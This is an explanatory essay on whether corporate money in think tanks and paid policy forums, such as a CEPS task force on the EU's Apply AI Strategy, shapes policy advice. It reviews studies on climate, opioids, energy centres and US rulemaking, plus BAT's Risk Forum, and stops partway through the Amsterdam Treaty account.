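# How paid multistakeholder consultations shape the content of AI policy

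## What is a paid multistakeholder consultation?

A multistakeholder consultation is a process in which companies, officials, academics and civil society groups discuss a policy question and usually produce recommendations. Civil society groups are non-profits that speak for public causes or for affected people, such as consumer, rights and patient groups. Governments organise many of these consultations. Others are organised by think tanks, which publish policy research and advice without being a government body or a political party. A think tank's consultation is paid when some of the participants fund it through fees, memberships or sponsorship.

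This format suits AI well because the officials who write the rules usually know less about the systems than the companies that build them, and those companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from the rules. Companies are therefore willing to pay for a place in the discussion, and officials are often glad to have them. The worry is that the payment shapes the advice, which then shapes the rules.

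Company money can reach policy advice through funded think tanks, paid seats and closed deliberation. A funded think tank takes grants, yearly membership fees or commissions from companies and publishes research under its own name. Any effect of the money will be on what the think tank publishes or which subjects it avoids. A paid seat is a place in a forum that depends on a fee, membership or sponsorship. The company pays to be present and speaks for itself. Closed deliberation is policy discussion without public access, a published record or attribution of views. It need not involve money, but it limits how much outsiders can later learn about what paying participants asked for.

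### The CEPS Task Force on the Apply AI Strategy

One current forum in Brussels, run by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), combines all three channels. CEPS is a think tank founded in 1983 that also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It runs "task forces", which are series of closed meetings that end in a report with recommendations. In May 2026, CEPS (2026) announced a task force on the Apply AI Strategy, the European Commission's October 2025 plan to spread the use of AI across eleven sectors. The task force runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with separate tracks for healthcare and pharmaceuticals; cars, mobility and transport; and government.

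Anyone with expertise in the subject may join, whether from a company, trade association, consumer group, university or public authority. The CEPS prospectus lists the following fees, in euros and before 21% VAT.

| Participant | One track | Two tracks | Three tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CEPS members* | | | |
| Premium corporate, premium institutional, academia | free | free | free |
| Corporate members and associations | 2,200 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
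| Institutional members | 1,200 | 2,200 | 3,200 |
| Civil society organisations | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| *Non-members* | | | |
| Corporations and associations | 4,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Institutions | 1,500 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Civil society organisations | 400 | 750 | 1,100 |
| Academic and policy observers | free | free | free |

CEPS also invites sponsors, at no published price, and offers them "a leading role in shaping the Task Force's agenda and visibility".

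There are nine working sessions, three per track, each lasting up to four hours. The June sessions dealt with flagship projects in each sector. CEPS scheduled sessions on shared support, such as computing centres and data spaces, for September and October, and sessions on governance and European technological sovereignty for November and December. Speakers open each session, and discussion follows. Members can read every document and may send in a presentation or other material a week ahead. CEPS expects them to attend at least two of the three sessions in their track.

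The Chatham House Rule applies throughout, so participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else who took part. CEPS applies the Rule a little more loosely. It promises to publish the names of members and observers, so outsiders will be able to learn who belonged to the task force but not who argued for what.

In January 2027 the rapporteurs, who are CEPS researchers and outside academics, are to draft the final report and three shorter policy briefs. Members can then comment on the drafts and contribute written passages, which the rapporteurs can edit or refuse. Publication is planned for February. CEPS says its researchers do all the research and drafting, yet it promises to credit participating organisations as co-authors. Its standard disclaimer makes the rapporteurs solely responsible for the content and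 adds that members do not necessarily endorse the conclusions. Oddly, a company can therefore be credited as a co-author of the report and still disown anything in it.

CEPS's general integrity rules are stricter in tone. In its statement on the independence of research, CEPS says that members can "in no circumstances" determine research results, policy recommendations or the agenda of meetings, and it limits any one corporate donor to 2.5% of CEPS's annual income. On the task force's own page, CEPS repeats that members' contributions do not determine the conclusions. However, the prospectus lists "steer the research agenda of the meetings" among the members' tasks. Perhaps members steer and CEPS has the final say, but only someone who had seen the drafts and the comments on them could judge whether it works that way in practice.

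Many companies join a task force through general membership, which covers more than task forces. CEPS's *Corporate membership* page offers two levels. For €15,000 a year, a company receives two private briefings with the chief executive or senior researchers, access to closed-door roundtables, half-price entry to task forces and a say on research priorities through an annual survey. For €30,000, it receives four briefings, free entry to task forces, a speaker at the annual conference and the chance to co-organise one event a year at no charge. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services were all corporate members in 2025, according to CEPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Membership fees, including those from embassies and charities, made up 13.5% of income that year, and projects for private organisations another 11.7%. EU institutions supplied over 40%. Companies therefore do not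 provide most of CEPS's income, and no single company could threaten its survival by leaving. However, the 2.5% limit applies to each donor separately and does not restrict the total from companies that want the same thing.

### The case for paying participants

The people whom officials regulate or subsidise hold much of the knowledge that officials need. The task force's health track, for instance, is to examine which uses of AI in medicine need cloud computing when many European hospitals still rely on local servers. Officials have to know this when they decide where to place public computing capacity, and the hospitals and their suppliers can explain it. Chatham House argues that its Rule creates a trusted setting for difficult discussions. An engineer may admit that a product works badly if nobody will quote them afterwards.

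According to the prospectus for a related group, CEPS's *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world* (2025), the fee covers staff research, meetings, documents, the launch event, press work, and distribution of the report to industry and policy circles. Public money could pay for this instead, but a think tank that depends on the Commission for its income has a reason to soften its criticism of the Commission.

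Critics accept some of this but still object. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, argued in *Thinking allowed?* (2016) that Brussels think tanks give companies a respectable route to decision-makers. CEPS answered that it did no lobbying, because its meetings served research and debate and none of its staff put forward a specific interest. Friends of Europe, another Brussels think tank, pointed out that its members mostly have competing interests. The campaigners replied that companies that compete in the market often agree about policy. That seems right for some questions and wrong for others. A car maker and a cloud provider may disagree about who controls the data from a vehicle but agree that compliance should cost less. Both sides can be right about lobbying, because an organisation that does not lobby can still host people who do.

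### How a discussion could reach a rule

A paid forum could affect policy at five points, and the evidence needed is different at each.

A paid consultation starts with the choice of topic. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and options people consider before they decide anything. The Apply AI task force covers AI adoption, and its five issue areas are use cases, infrastructure, data, flagship projects and sovereignty. It treats safety as a condition of deployment, for example in the validation of medical systems or human oversight of automated decisions in government. This focus follows from the Commission's own strategy, so the members' fees did not cause it. The pitch to car companies is more explicit about influence, offering participants a way "to shape priorities before positions harden". Influence of this kind is hard to see later, because there is no record of rejecting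 an option that nobody raised.

A paid forum can also revive a topic that policymakers have dropped. In early 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, a 2022 plan to help people claim compensation for harm done by AI, saying legislators were unlikely to agree on it. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that some in industry welcomed the decision. CEPS nevertheless convened a task force, *The European approach to liability for the AI Age*. Its four sessions, planned for June to October 2025, were to cover gaps in existing law, the standard of liability, how victims can prove that an AI system caused their loss, and how to divide responsibility among developers and users. CEPS announced policy briefs and a final report proposing minimum standards across the EU. Its 2025 annual report, however, lists the task force neither among those that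 finished that year nor among those still running. The case suggests that paid forums do not always follow industry's wishes, but also that reviving a topic may not produce any result.

Once the topic is chosen, fees can limit who takes part, but civil society groups get a large discount. A non-member group pays €1,100 for all three tracks, about a ninth of the company price. Staff time may be a greater obstacle for a small organisation. Whatever the reason, participation can be lopsided. By CEPS's own count, the 2025 task force on quantum-safe encryption had 31 participants: 11 from private organisations, 11 from EU bodies, seven from universities and think tanks, one from a national research agency and one from civil society. Officials may well have defended the public interest, but only the civil society participant was there specifically to do so from outside government and academia.

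Participants gain influence over the discussion by preparing material, attending regularly and helping to select the speakers, whom CEPS chooses "in cooperation with" its members. They can also influence the report by commenting on drafts. A request to soften one recommendation may matter more than an hour of discussion, and it is the easiest kind of influence to document if the drafts survive. CEPS intends its recommendations for the Apply AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for the strategy, but officials may also attend the sessions as observers and can share an argument with colleagues months before the report appears.

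### Regulatory capture

The worst outcome people fear from such a process is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the expense of the public interest. Scholars disagree about how much the term should cover. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, uses it broadly for any process through which special interests affect state intervention. On that definition, one successful comment on a draft law would count. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss use a narrower definition, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. It requires that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the industry "consistently or repeatedly", and that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Neither a single concession nor a rule that merely happens to suit companies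 meets that definition.

The narrower definition is more useful here, but people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to the statutes that elected legislators have passed. For AI in Europe, the nearest equivalent would be the aims written into the AI Act, the EU's general law on the technology. Capture would then mean a steady drift away from those aims in guidance and enforcement.

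Regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials who depend on companies for their facts can come to share the companies' view of what is practical. *Law Proofing the Future* treats AI as a field at special risk because innovation is fast, regulators lack information and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Regulators' lack of knowledge is the reason for consulting companies, but it also makes capture easier.

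None of this is evidence that capture has occurred. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They compare the usual reasoning to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with the victim, when the quarrel justifies only an investigation. Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, although it records only one man's prediction. The CEPS prospectus deserves the same caution. It tells prospective members that joining is "an investment in policy impact", but it is an advertisement, and therefore weak evidence that membership has that impact.

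### Selection and influence

If groups with industry money agree with industry more often than other groups do, there are two possible explanations. One is selection, meaning the funder chose groups that already agreed with it. The other is influence, meaning the money changed what the groups say.

Suppose 50 of 100 think tanks oppose a proposed rule, and industry funds 40 of the opponents and 10 of the others. Then 40 of the 50 funded groups (80%) oppose the rule, compared with 10 of the 50 unfunded groups (20%), even though no group has changed its position.

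Influence can produce the same figures. Suppose only 20 of the 100 groups oppose the rule at the start, and industry funds 50 groups without regard to their views, so that 10 of the 50 are opponents. Another 30 of the funded groups then switch because of the money. Now 40 of the 50 funded groups oppose the rule, and so do 10 of the 50 unfunded ones, so a researcher who arrives at this point again sees 80% and 20%. The only difference is that the number of opponents rose from 20 to 50, whereas in the first case it stayed at 50.

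Selection can also do harm. In the earlier case, where nobody changed position, if each unfunded group publishes one paper a year and each funded group can afford two, opponents of the rule publish 90 papers (80 from funded groups and 10 from unfunded ones) and everyone else publishes 60. Officials will then find that 60% of the literature is against a rule that half of the think tanks oppose.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to know what the groups said before they were funded. Comparing them with similar unfunded groups over the same years also helps, because a scandal or a new technology can change everyone's position at once. The evidence is stronger still when funding starts or stops for reasons unrelated to a group's views. If a donor goes bankrupt and its former grantees move back towards the position of the unfunded groups, influence is the more likely explanation.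 Grant conditions and correspondence can show what a funder asked for. For a task force, the most direct test would be to compare the draft that members received with the text that CEPS published.

The liability task force shows that the dates of published positions are useful but limited evidence of whether funding shaped them. In February 2025, some months before the task force first met, a CEPS (2025) commentary argued for holding accountable those who develop, sell or deploy harmful AI. If the task force were to recommend liability rules, its participants' fees could not be the source of that view. But CEPS had corporate members long before 2025, so earlier corporate money could have influenced the commentary. A group that hopes for a grant may also adjust its position before it applies, and the funder will then seem to have chosen it for a view it already held. Influence is even harder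 to detect when a think tank drops a subject because a funder would dislike it, since that leaves no position to compare. Only internal papers or staff testimony could reveal the reason.

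## Does corporate funding change what think tanks say?

In most fields researchers have studied, groups with corporate money take the company's side more often than groups without it. It is much less certain that the money changed anyone's position, because nearly all of these researchers compared funded and unfunded groups without checking what the funded ones had said before. The best evidence comes from a study of American non-profits, only some of which are think tanks. It suggests that grants modestly affect which rules a group comments on, and have a weaker effect on what the group writes.

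### Climate-sceptic organisations

The sociologist Justin Farrell built the largest collection of texts on this question for *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015). He identified 164 organisations that had promoted doubt about human-caused climate change, including think tanks, trade associations and public relations firms. He gathered everything they had published on the subject from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 documents. He used tax records to identify which organisations had received money in those years from ExxonMobil or from the family foundations behind Koch Industries, an oil and chemicals group.

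Farrell then measured how closely each organisation's texts resembled climate coverage from the same year in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Times* and *USA Today*. He used latent semantic analysis, which turns each text into a list of numbers reflecting which words tend to occur together, then scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. Organisations tied to either donor scored significantly higher, even after he controlled for their assets, type, age and place in the network. These organisations were also better connected to the other sceptical groups through shared board members and staff. The amount of corporate money made no difference to how well connected a group was.

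All 164 organisations were already sceptical, so the data cannot show whether money made any of them sceptical. It is also unclear what closeness to newspaper text means, because journalists may have borrowed from the groups, or the groups may have spent more of their time responding to the news.

Farrell's companion paper on the same organisations, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, gives mixed evidence on whether funding changed what they said. According to DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, 84 of the 164 groups had taken money from one or both donors. Those groups were far more likely to argue that carbon dioxide is good for the planet, and somewhat more likely to blame climate change on natural cycles. Mother Jones, in *Here's a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding*, noted that the carbon dioxide argument took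 off around 2008 and that groups without corporate money never adopted it. But funding made little or no difference to how much the groups attacked Al Gore or argued about cap and trade, the scheme of tradable emission permits then before Congress. If the donors had been paying for arguments, one would expect the groups they funded to argue more about cap and trade, since the scheme would have cost the donors money. DeSmog also acknowledged that the donors may have chosen groups that already praised carbon dioxide.

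Better funding data might settle the question, but they are scarce. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021) tried to link the specific claims of conservative think tanks to the ten most connected donors in the movement, but merging the texts with the available funding records left 14 observations.

### University energy centres

University energy centres resemble ordinary think tanks more than Farrell's organisations do, since they publish reports for policymakers and cover many subjects. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022), the economists Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp analysed over a million sentences from these reports. They measured tone with VADER, a program that uses fixed rules to rate the words in a sentence as positive or negative. According to the Russell Sage Foundation,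 the sample covered 26 centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while those less dependent on such funding favoured renewables.

The most detailed criticism comes from Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University, who are not disinterested. Bordoff belongs to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, which the study classed as fossil-funded. (Almond teaches at the same Columbia school.) *Comments on Almond et al.* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) points out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence and can't tell what the mood is about. It gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." Bordoff and Heal took the 1,556 sentences that mentioned natural gas in the centre's own reports and asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude towards the gas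 itself. VADER had rated 68% of them positive, while ChatGPT rated 24% positive and 65% neutral.

They also found that about a third of the "sentences" were stray text from PDF files, such as page headers, table entries and references, and that VADER had rated almost 80% of these positive. The passage with the second-highest score was a series of footnotes from a guide to Chinese climate policy.

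They also object to the comparison. Their centre writes about markets and geopolitics, including Russia's gas exports to Europe, while many of the unfunded centres concentrate on climate change. A report about supply security will discuss gas differently from a report about emissions, whoever pays for it. The comparison group left out Harvard's Belfer Center, which works on similar topics to Columbia's. Some of the original results also pointed in the opposite direction, with the centres that had less fossil funding more favourable towards oil, and more favourable towards gas than wind.

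These faults are serious and checkable, but they do not quite show that the gap between the two groups is false. Measurement errors create a false gap only if they are more common in one group, and Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own centre. A difference in error rates is plausible, because reports on trade and markets are full of words like "growth" and "security". The centre's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025) cites a September 2025 working paper, which found that the original analysis does not support the conclusion that funding influenced the centre's research. The question remains open for the other centres. The 2022 result is best treated as unproven until someone scores every centre's reports with a tool that can identify what is being praised.

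### Opioid makers and patient groups

Positions are usually easier to measure in medical research, because groups must say whether they support a particular proposal. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline that discourages doctors from prescribing opioids for chronic pain. In a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Lin and colleagues (2017) examined comments on the guideline from 158 organisations, including doctors' associations and patient advocates. Groups with money from opioid manufacturers were more likely to oppose it than groups with no health-industry funding, as Pacific Standard reported in *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. But only 38% of the opioid-funded groups opposed it, according to Anson in *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study*.

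The contrast is sharper among patient groups alone. Of the 17 groups without industry funding, 15 supported the guideline, compared with four of the nine funded by opioid makers. None of those nine disclosed the funding in its submission. If funding were unrelated to position, a gap that large in that direction would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. But the sample is small, and if just one of the five funded opponents had supported the guideline, the figure would be about eight in a hundred.

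Selection is also plausible here. People with chronic pain who rely on opioids had their own reasons to fear a guideline that discouraged prescriptions, and an opioid maker looking for a patient group to fund will naturally pick one that represents them. Anson, who edits a news site on chronic pain, accused the study's two main authors of a conflict of interest and a bias against opioids. That would be a reason to check their coding of the letters, but it does not explain the pattern. *CDC Guidelines Study*, a critical column by Ziegler on the same site, quotes their fairly modest conclusion, which called for greater transparency about the financial relationships.

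There are also allegations of direct control, which no one could detect from the figures. The Intercept (2015) reported that the Pain Care Forum, a coalition funded by Purdue Pharma and other opioid makers, had organised opposition to the guideline. The City of Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that Purdue's chief in-house lobbyist controlled the forum. If so, the forum was closer to a company's own lobbying operation than to an independent group with a corporate donor.

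For *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (2020), Fabbri, Parker and colleagues searched for all the research up to January 2018 on drug and device makers' funding of patient groups. They found 26 studies, each of which looked at a single point in time. Estimates of the share of groups that took industry money ranged from 20% to 83%. Only four of the studies, including the opioid study, compared funding with what the groups said.

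Another of the four covered consumer and patient organisations with official ties to the European Medicines Agency. All six industry-funded groups supported a bigger role for drug companies in giving information to patients, and none of the five unfunded groups did. But the two sets hardly differed on whether companies should be able to advertise on television and radio (17% of funded groups against 20% of unfunded groups). A study of breast screening checked 16 groups' websites for 17 items about possible harms. Funded groups mentioned 3.7 items on average and unfunded groups 10, but with so few groups the difference was not statistically significant.

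The remaining study concerned a plan to cut drug costs in Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Of the 147 patient groups that opposed the plan, 110 (75%) had industry funding. The study includes no comparable figure for the plan's supporters. As many as 83% of groups receive industry money, so 75% may not be unusual.

Fabbri and colleagues concluded that funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests, but rated the certainty of this evidence "very low", the lowest grade on the scale that medical reviewers use. They also warned that sponsors might have picked groups that already agreed with them.

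### Tobacco

No study seems to have tracked the positions of tobacco-funded think tanks before and after they got the money, though tobacco companies' use of outside experts is notorious. The nearest quantitative evidence is about scientific review articles. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the health researcher Lisa Bero described an analysis of reviews on secondhand smoke. Reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely to conclude that the smoke was harmless, and sponsorship was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

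A figure like that is usually an odds ratio, which looks much larger than the ratio of probabilities when nearly all the sponsored reviews agree. The difference between sponsored and other reviews is still very large, but it is weaker evidence about think tanks than it seems. A company that commissions a review chooses its author and subject, while general support for an institution gives the company less control.

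### Corporate grants and comments on US rules

The studies so far lack a record of what the same group said with and without a grant. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) uses one from US federal rulemaking. An agency that wants to make a rule publishes a proposal and takes written comments from the public, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes the final rule with a discussion of the comments. Both companies and non-profits comment, and their comments are public and dated.

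The researchers started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, of which 532 had charitable foundations. American foundations must list grants above $5,000 in their tax returns. The returns give each recipient's name, city and state, which the researchers used to find the recipients in a national register of non-profits. They also downloaded 981,232 comments that organisations had submitted to federal agencies from 2003 to 2016, and used a program to extract the organisations' names. After linking the two sets of names, they had 16,008 comments from 892 companies and 52,488 comments from about 11,000 non-profits that had received a grant at some point.

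They then checked, for every possible pair of a company and a non-profit in every year, whether the two had commented on the same rule and whether the company's foundation had given the non-profit money in that year or the year before. A random pair commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of cases. The table shows how much higher that rate was after a recent grant, under increasingly strict comparisons.

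| What the comparison holds constant | Increase after a grant (percentage points) | Increase relative to the 0.175% average |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.167 | 667% |
| Year, and how active each company and each non-profit usually is | 0.727 | 415% |
| Year, and the usual behaviour of each company and non-profit as a pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The pair's usual behaviour, and how active each side was that year | 0.080 | 46% |

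The top row compares funded and unfunded groups directly and shows a very large gap. The third row compares each pair only with itself over time, which removes nearly nine-tenths of that gap. Most of the association between grants and shared comments therefore reflects lasting ties. For example, a drug company funds health charities, and both comment on health rules every year. The remaining association is a 76% increase on a very small base, or roughly one extra shared comment for every 750 cases in which a pair had a recent grant.

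A bank and a housing charity may often comment on the same rules because both care about housing. Comparing the charity with other charities would then make a grant from the bank look important even if it had no effect. Comparing the charity's record just after a grant with its record in other years removes that problem, because its interest in housing is present throughout.

The timing of grants also suggests that funding influences comments. In the strictest comparison, shared comments were associated with grants made before a comment but not with grants made in the year after it. If companies simply gave to groups that were working on the same issue at the time, grants should come after comments about as often as before. Bertrand and colleagues also isolated pairs in which no other grant followed the first for five years, and found that shared commenting rose sharply after that first grant.

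This method has two limitations. If a company funds a group every year and the group adjusts what it says a little each year to suit the company, that influence is already part of the pair's usual behaviour, and the third row will not show it. The method also does not rule out one form of selection. Large companies keep staff in Washington who follow the agencies daily. A company that hears of a coming rule may give money to a group it knows will object, and the group then has the staff time to write a comment it already wanted to write. The grant would come before the comment, as in the data, without anyone having changed their mind. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", as opposed to "comments-for-sale".

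To tell these apart, they turned each comment into numbers with the same family of techniques that Farrell used, and measured how similar the company's comment was to the non-profit's. Across 168,347 pairs of comments on the same rule, similarity was 4.7% of a standard deviation higher after a recent grant. The increase was 6.1% of a standard deviation when they compared each pair with its own usual similarity, and 3.2% when they compared only companies in one industry and non-profits of one type writing to one agency. A shift of 6% of a standard deviation would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd.

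These estimates are less certain than the ones about shared commenting. The 6.1% and 3.2% figures are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. When the researchers included past and future grants in the same analysis, neither estimate was generally significant, although the one for future grants was much smaller.

Comments that use similar words can still take opposite positions, so the researchers also counted the negative words in each comment to see whether donor and recipient were equally hostile to the rule. Grants had no effect on this measure. The researchers took this as reassurance that grantees were not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against the donors' positions. The result also doesn't support the stronger claim that grants bring a group's stance into line with the donor's. But counting negative words is a crude way to measure a position, for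 much the same reason that VADER was, and could have missed a real shift.

One example from Bertrand and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether funding changed what a group said. Bank of America gave the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works for affordable housing and credit for low-income families, $150,000 in 2010. In 2011 both commented on a rule that would have made lenders keep a 5% stake in many of the mortgages they issued, and both warned that its conditions on down payments would shut people out of home ownership. The money may have encouraged the institute to write. But a group that helps poorer families buy homes would have its own reasons to object to a 20% down payment. The researchers say they do not allege deception in this case.

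The grants also coincided with more attention from the agencies. When a company's recent grantee commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment, compared with other companies' comments on that rule. In agencies that usually name commenters, the discussion also cited the company 33% more often. Across all agencies, the citation effect was much smaller and sometimes not significant. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change the results. However, a company that cares a great deal about a rule will probably both write a better comment and rally its allies, so the agency may be responding to the better comment. The researchers compared comments with the agency's discussion because the legal text is too unlike a comment for their method, so the figures measure attention more directly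 than they measure changes to the law.

The data cover hospitals, charities and environmental campaigners as well as think tanks, and the study has no separate estimate for think tanks. The tax returns also omit money that companies give directly rather than through a foundation. The study may so understate the role of money, because a company that wanted to hide a payment would give it directly, leaving no public record.

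### The think tanks' defence

Think tanks that take corporate money usually say that donors have no control over what they write. Columbia's energy centre says that its contributions are general gifts, which it can allocate as it likes, and that it labels the rare sponsored projects. Purdue Pharma likewise described its support for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, as "unrestricted grants". Such terms prevent a donor from ordering a conclusion, but the recipient can still hope for another grant next year. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift, also unrestricted, from the Coca-Cola Foundation to the American professional body for children's dentists. The dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift they began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear". One case cannot prove that the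 gift caused the change, but here the dentists' position is on record both before and after it.

Internal rules on independence might make a difference, but Fabbri and colleagues found no study that compared the rules of industry-funded groups with those of unfunded ones. The share of patient groups with a policy on corporate sponsorship ranged from 2% to 64% across samples. When patient organisations defended their voluntary codes, Fabbri and colleagues replied in The BMJ (2020) that most codes written jointly with industry do not bar company employees from a group's governing board. In a sample of 104 large American patient groups, 36% had a drug, device or biotechnology executive on the board.

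A second defence of corporate funding is that an organisation with many donors can do without any one of them. This is true of many groups. In one of Fabbri's studies, only 15 of 594 American patient groups got a fifth or more of their income from industry, and the review *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (2026) also found that most groups do not depend on industry money, though a few rely on it heavily. In Farrell's results, a group's position in the network was related to whether it had any tie to the donors, but not to the size of the donations. This counts against the idea that companies buy influence by making groups dependent, since larger sums should then have gone with larger differences. But it also means that a small share of corporate income does not prove independence, because a modest grant may bring invitations and contacts that matter more than the money. A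 long list of donors also does not always mean a variety of interests. In one Dutch sample, 29 of 41 patient groups had money from two or more drug companies.

The defence that fits the data best is that companies fund people who already agree with them. The fall from 1.167 to 0.133 percentage points in the American data is about what we would expect if most corporate giving followed existing interests. Much of that giving has no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), which shares four authors with *Hall of Mirrors*, estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. But lasting agreement cannot explain why shared comments become more common just after a grant. For companies' choice of whom to fund to explain that too, they would have to spot each year which groups were about to agree with them on a particular rule, which some probably can.

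Even then the money would tilt the debate towards the company's side, and officials can allow for this only if they know who paid. In Fabbri's review, 27% of industry-funded patient groups disclosed the funding on their websites, in data from 2012 or earlier. In a leaked 2010 email about outside advocates for its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive stressed that the company had to stay "in the background", because people would trust the message less if they knew of its role.

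## What does a paid seat in a policy forum buy?

A company that pays for its own seat in a policy forum speaks for itself, so nobody has to ask whether the money changed its views. The puzzle is why the seat is worth the fee when the company could write to the same officials almost for free. The fee might buy access to people who are hard to reach, a say in what the forum discusses, or a say in the text it publishes. It might also buy the appearance that many different people agree, which a letter can't provide.

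Most forums leave no public record of which of these a company got. Two cases are better documented because lawsuits and a records request in the United States exposed private correspondence.

### British American Tobacco and the Risk Forum

In 1996 the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, set up a Risk Forum on behalf of British American Tobacco (BAT) and its allies to discuss how the EU should judge dangers to health and the environment. Smith, Fooks and colleagues showed this in *Working the System* (2010) and *Corporate Coalitions and Policy Making in the European Union* (2015). They reviewed about 6,800 internal documents that American litigation had forced tobacco companies to release, found 714 relevant ones, and interviewed officials and lobbyists. They write from a public health perspective, with funding from cancer and anti-smoking organisations, but they quote the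 documents at length.

BAT's managers wanted to prevent European bans on smoking in public places and on tobacco advertising. They worried about the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a serious hazard before scientists agree how likely it is. To counter it, they wanted the EU to put every proposed law through risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Risk assessment estimates how dangerous something is, so that officials can decide whether it needs regulating. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the good and bad effects of a proposed rule, usually in money.

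Cost-benefit analysis and rules for interpreting studies of disease could both help a cigarette company. If the EU adopted favorable rules, secondhand smoke would count as too small a risk to justify a law. Philip Morris, a rival of BAT, had already sought such rules in the United States. Cost-benefit analysis would help because a bar owner's lost sales are easy to price, while the health gains from a smoking ban are harder to price because they are spread across many people and many years. The accountants Ernst & Young also pointed out to BAT that because official statistics were poor, officials would give more weight to the industry's own figures and be readier to talk to the companies that held them.

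In an internal summary of the campaign, BAT's staff wrote that a government proposing a smoking ban should have to make a convincing case that secondhand smoke harms non-smokers and that a ban would improve health. Public health campaigners have promoted impact assessments (studies of a proposed law's likely effects) of their own, and many health officials would accept BAT's demand in general terms, but the difficulty lies in who decides what counts as convincing.

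In 1995 a consultancy, Charles Barker, advised BAT to campaign through a front organisation and to recruit drug, oil and chemical companies, which also objected to strict risk rules. BAT's staff considered using a centre-left think tank, to "confound the critics", before choosing the EPC. Officials were likely to see the EPC as neutral because it received money from the European Commission and was known for working on many subjects. It also helped that BAT's solicitor, Stuart Chalfen, was an old friend of the EPC's co-founder, Stanley Crossick.

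Chalfen wrote to companies that made regulated products, though apparently to no other tobacco company. By autumn 1996 BAT was in talks with SmithKline Beecham, Zeneca, Shell, BP and ICI. Eventually 22 other companies and organisations joined the Forum or took part in its events, including Coca-Cola, Siemens, HSBC and Tesco. Chalfen told prospective allies that the reforms would "protect in a fundamental manner the interests of European industry". By contrast, in a 1996 paper for policymakers, Crossick and the EPC adviser Bruce Ballantine described cost-benefit analysis as a "management tool" that would improve the quality of legislation. The EPC also presented the reforms as mainly helping small firms.

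Some non-profit groups belonged to the EPC, but the Risk Forum was by invitation and excluded them. Smith and colleagues infer that the companies probably wanted to keep control of what "better regulation" meant, because the slogan, which came to cover all these reforms, was vague enough for anyone to adopt. Charles Barker had warned that environmental campaigners might take over any risk guidelines and add sustainable development to the criteria. In 1997 Crossick reported that the Commission's health department was planning its own approach to risk assessment, which he called "dangerous". The exclusion lasted until 2007, when other EPC members pressed for admission and the Forum left to become a separate body, the European Risk Forum. By 2010, tobacco and chemical interests made up almost all of its membership. The health and environmental campaigners whom Smith and colleagues interviewed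 had not heard of the Better Regulation agenda until the EU officially adopted it.

#### The Amsterdam Treaty

The campaign first targeted the EU treaty, which governments were renegotiating in 1996 and 1997. The EPC and UNICE, the European employers' federation, each sent the negotiators a submission asking for compulsory cost-benefit analysis. Trade associations and well-connected industrialists lobbied the governments that seemed most sympathetic or that held the EU presidency, chiefly the British, German, Irish and Dutch. The British delegation then proposed a protocol, which the governments attached to the Treaty of Amsterdam.

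Under the protocol, the Commission should consult widely before it proposes legislation and keep any burden on governments, "economic operators" and citizens as small as possible and in proportion to the aim. BAT's internal summary calls this "an important victory", but the company had wanted more. The protocol mentions neither cost-benefit analysis nor risk assessment. Some drafts in BAT's own files are titled "Protocol concerning the Requirement for Cost-Benefit Analysis", wording the governments did not adopt.

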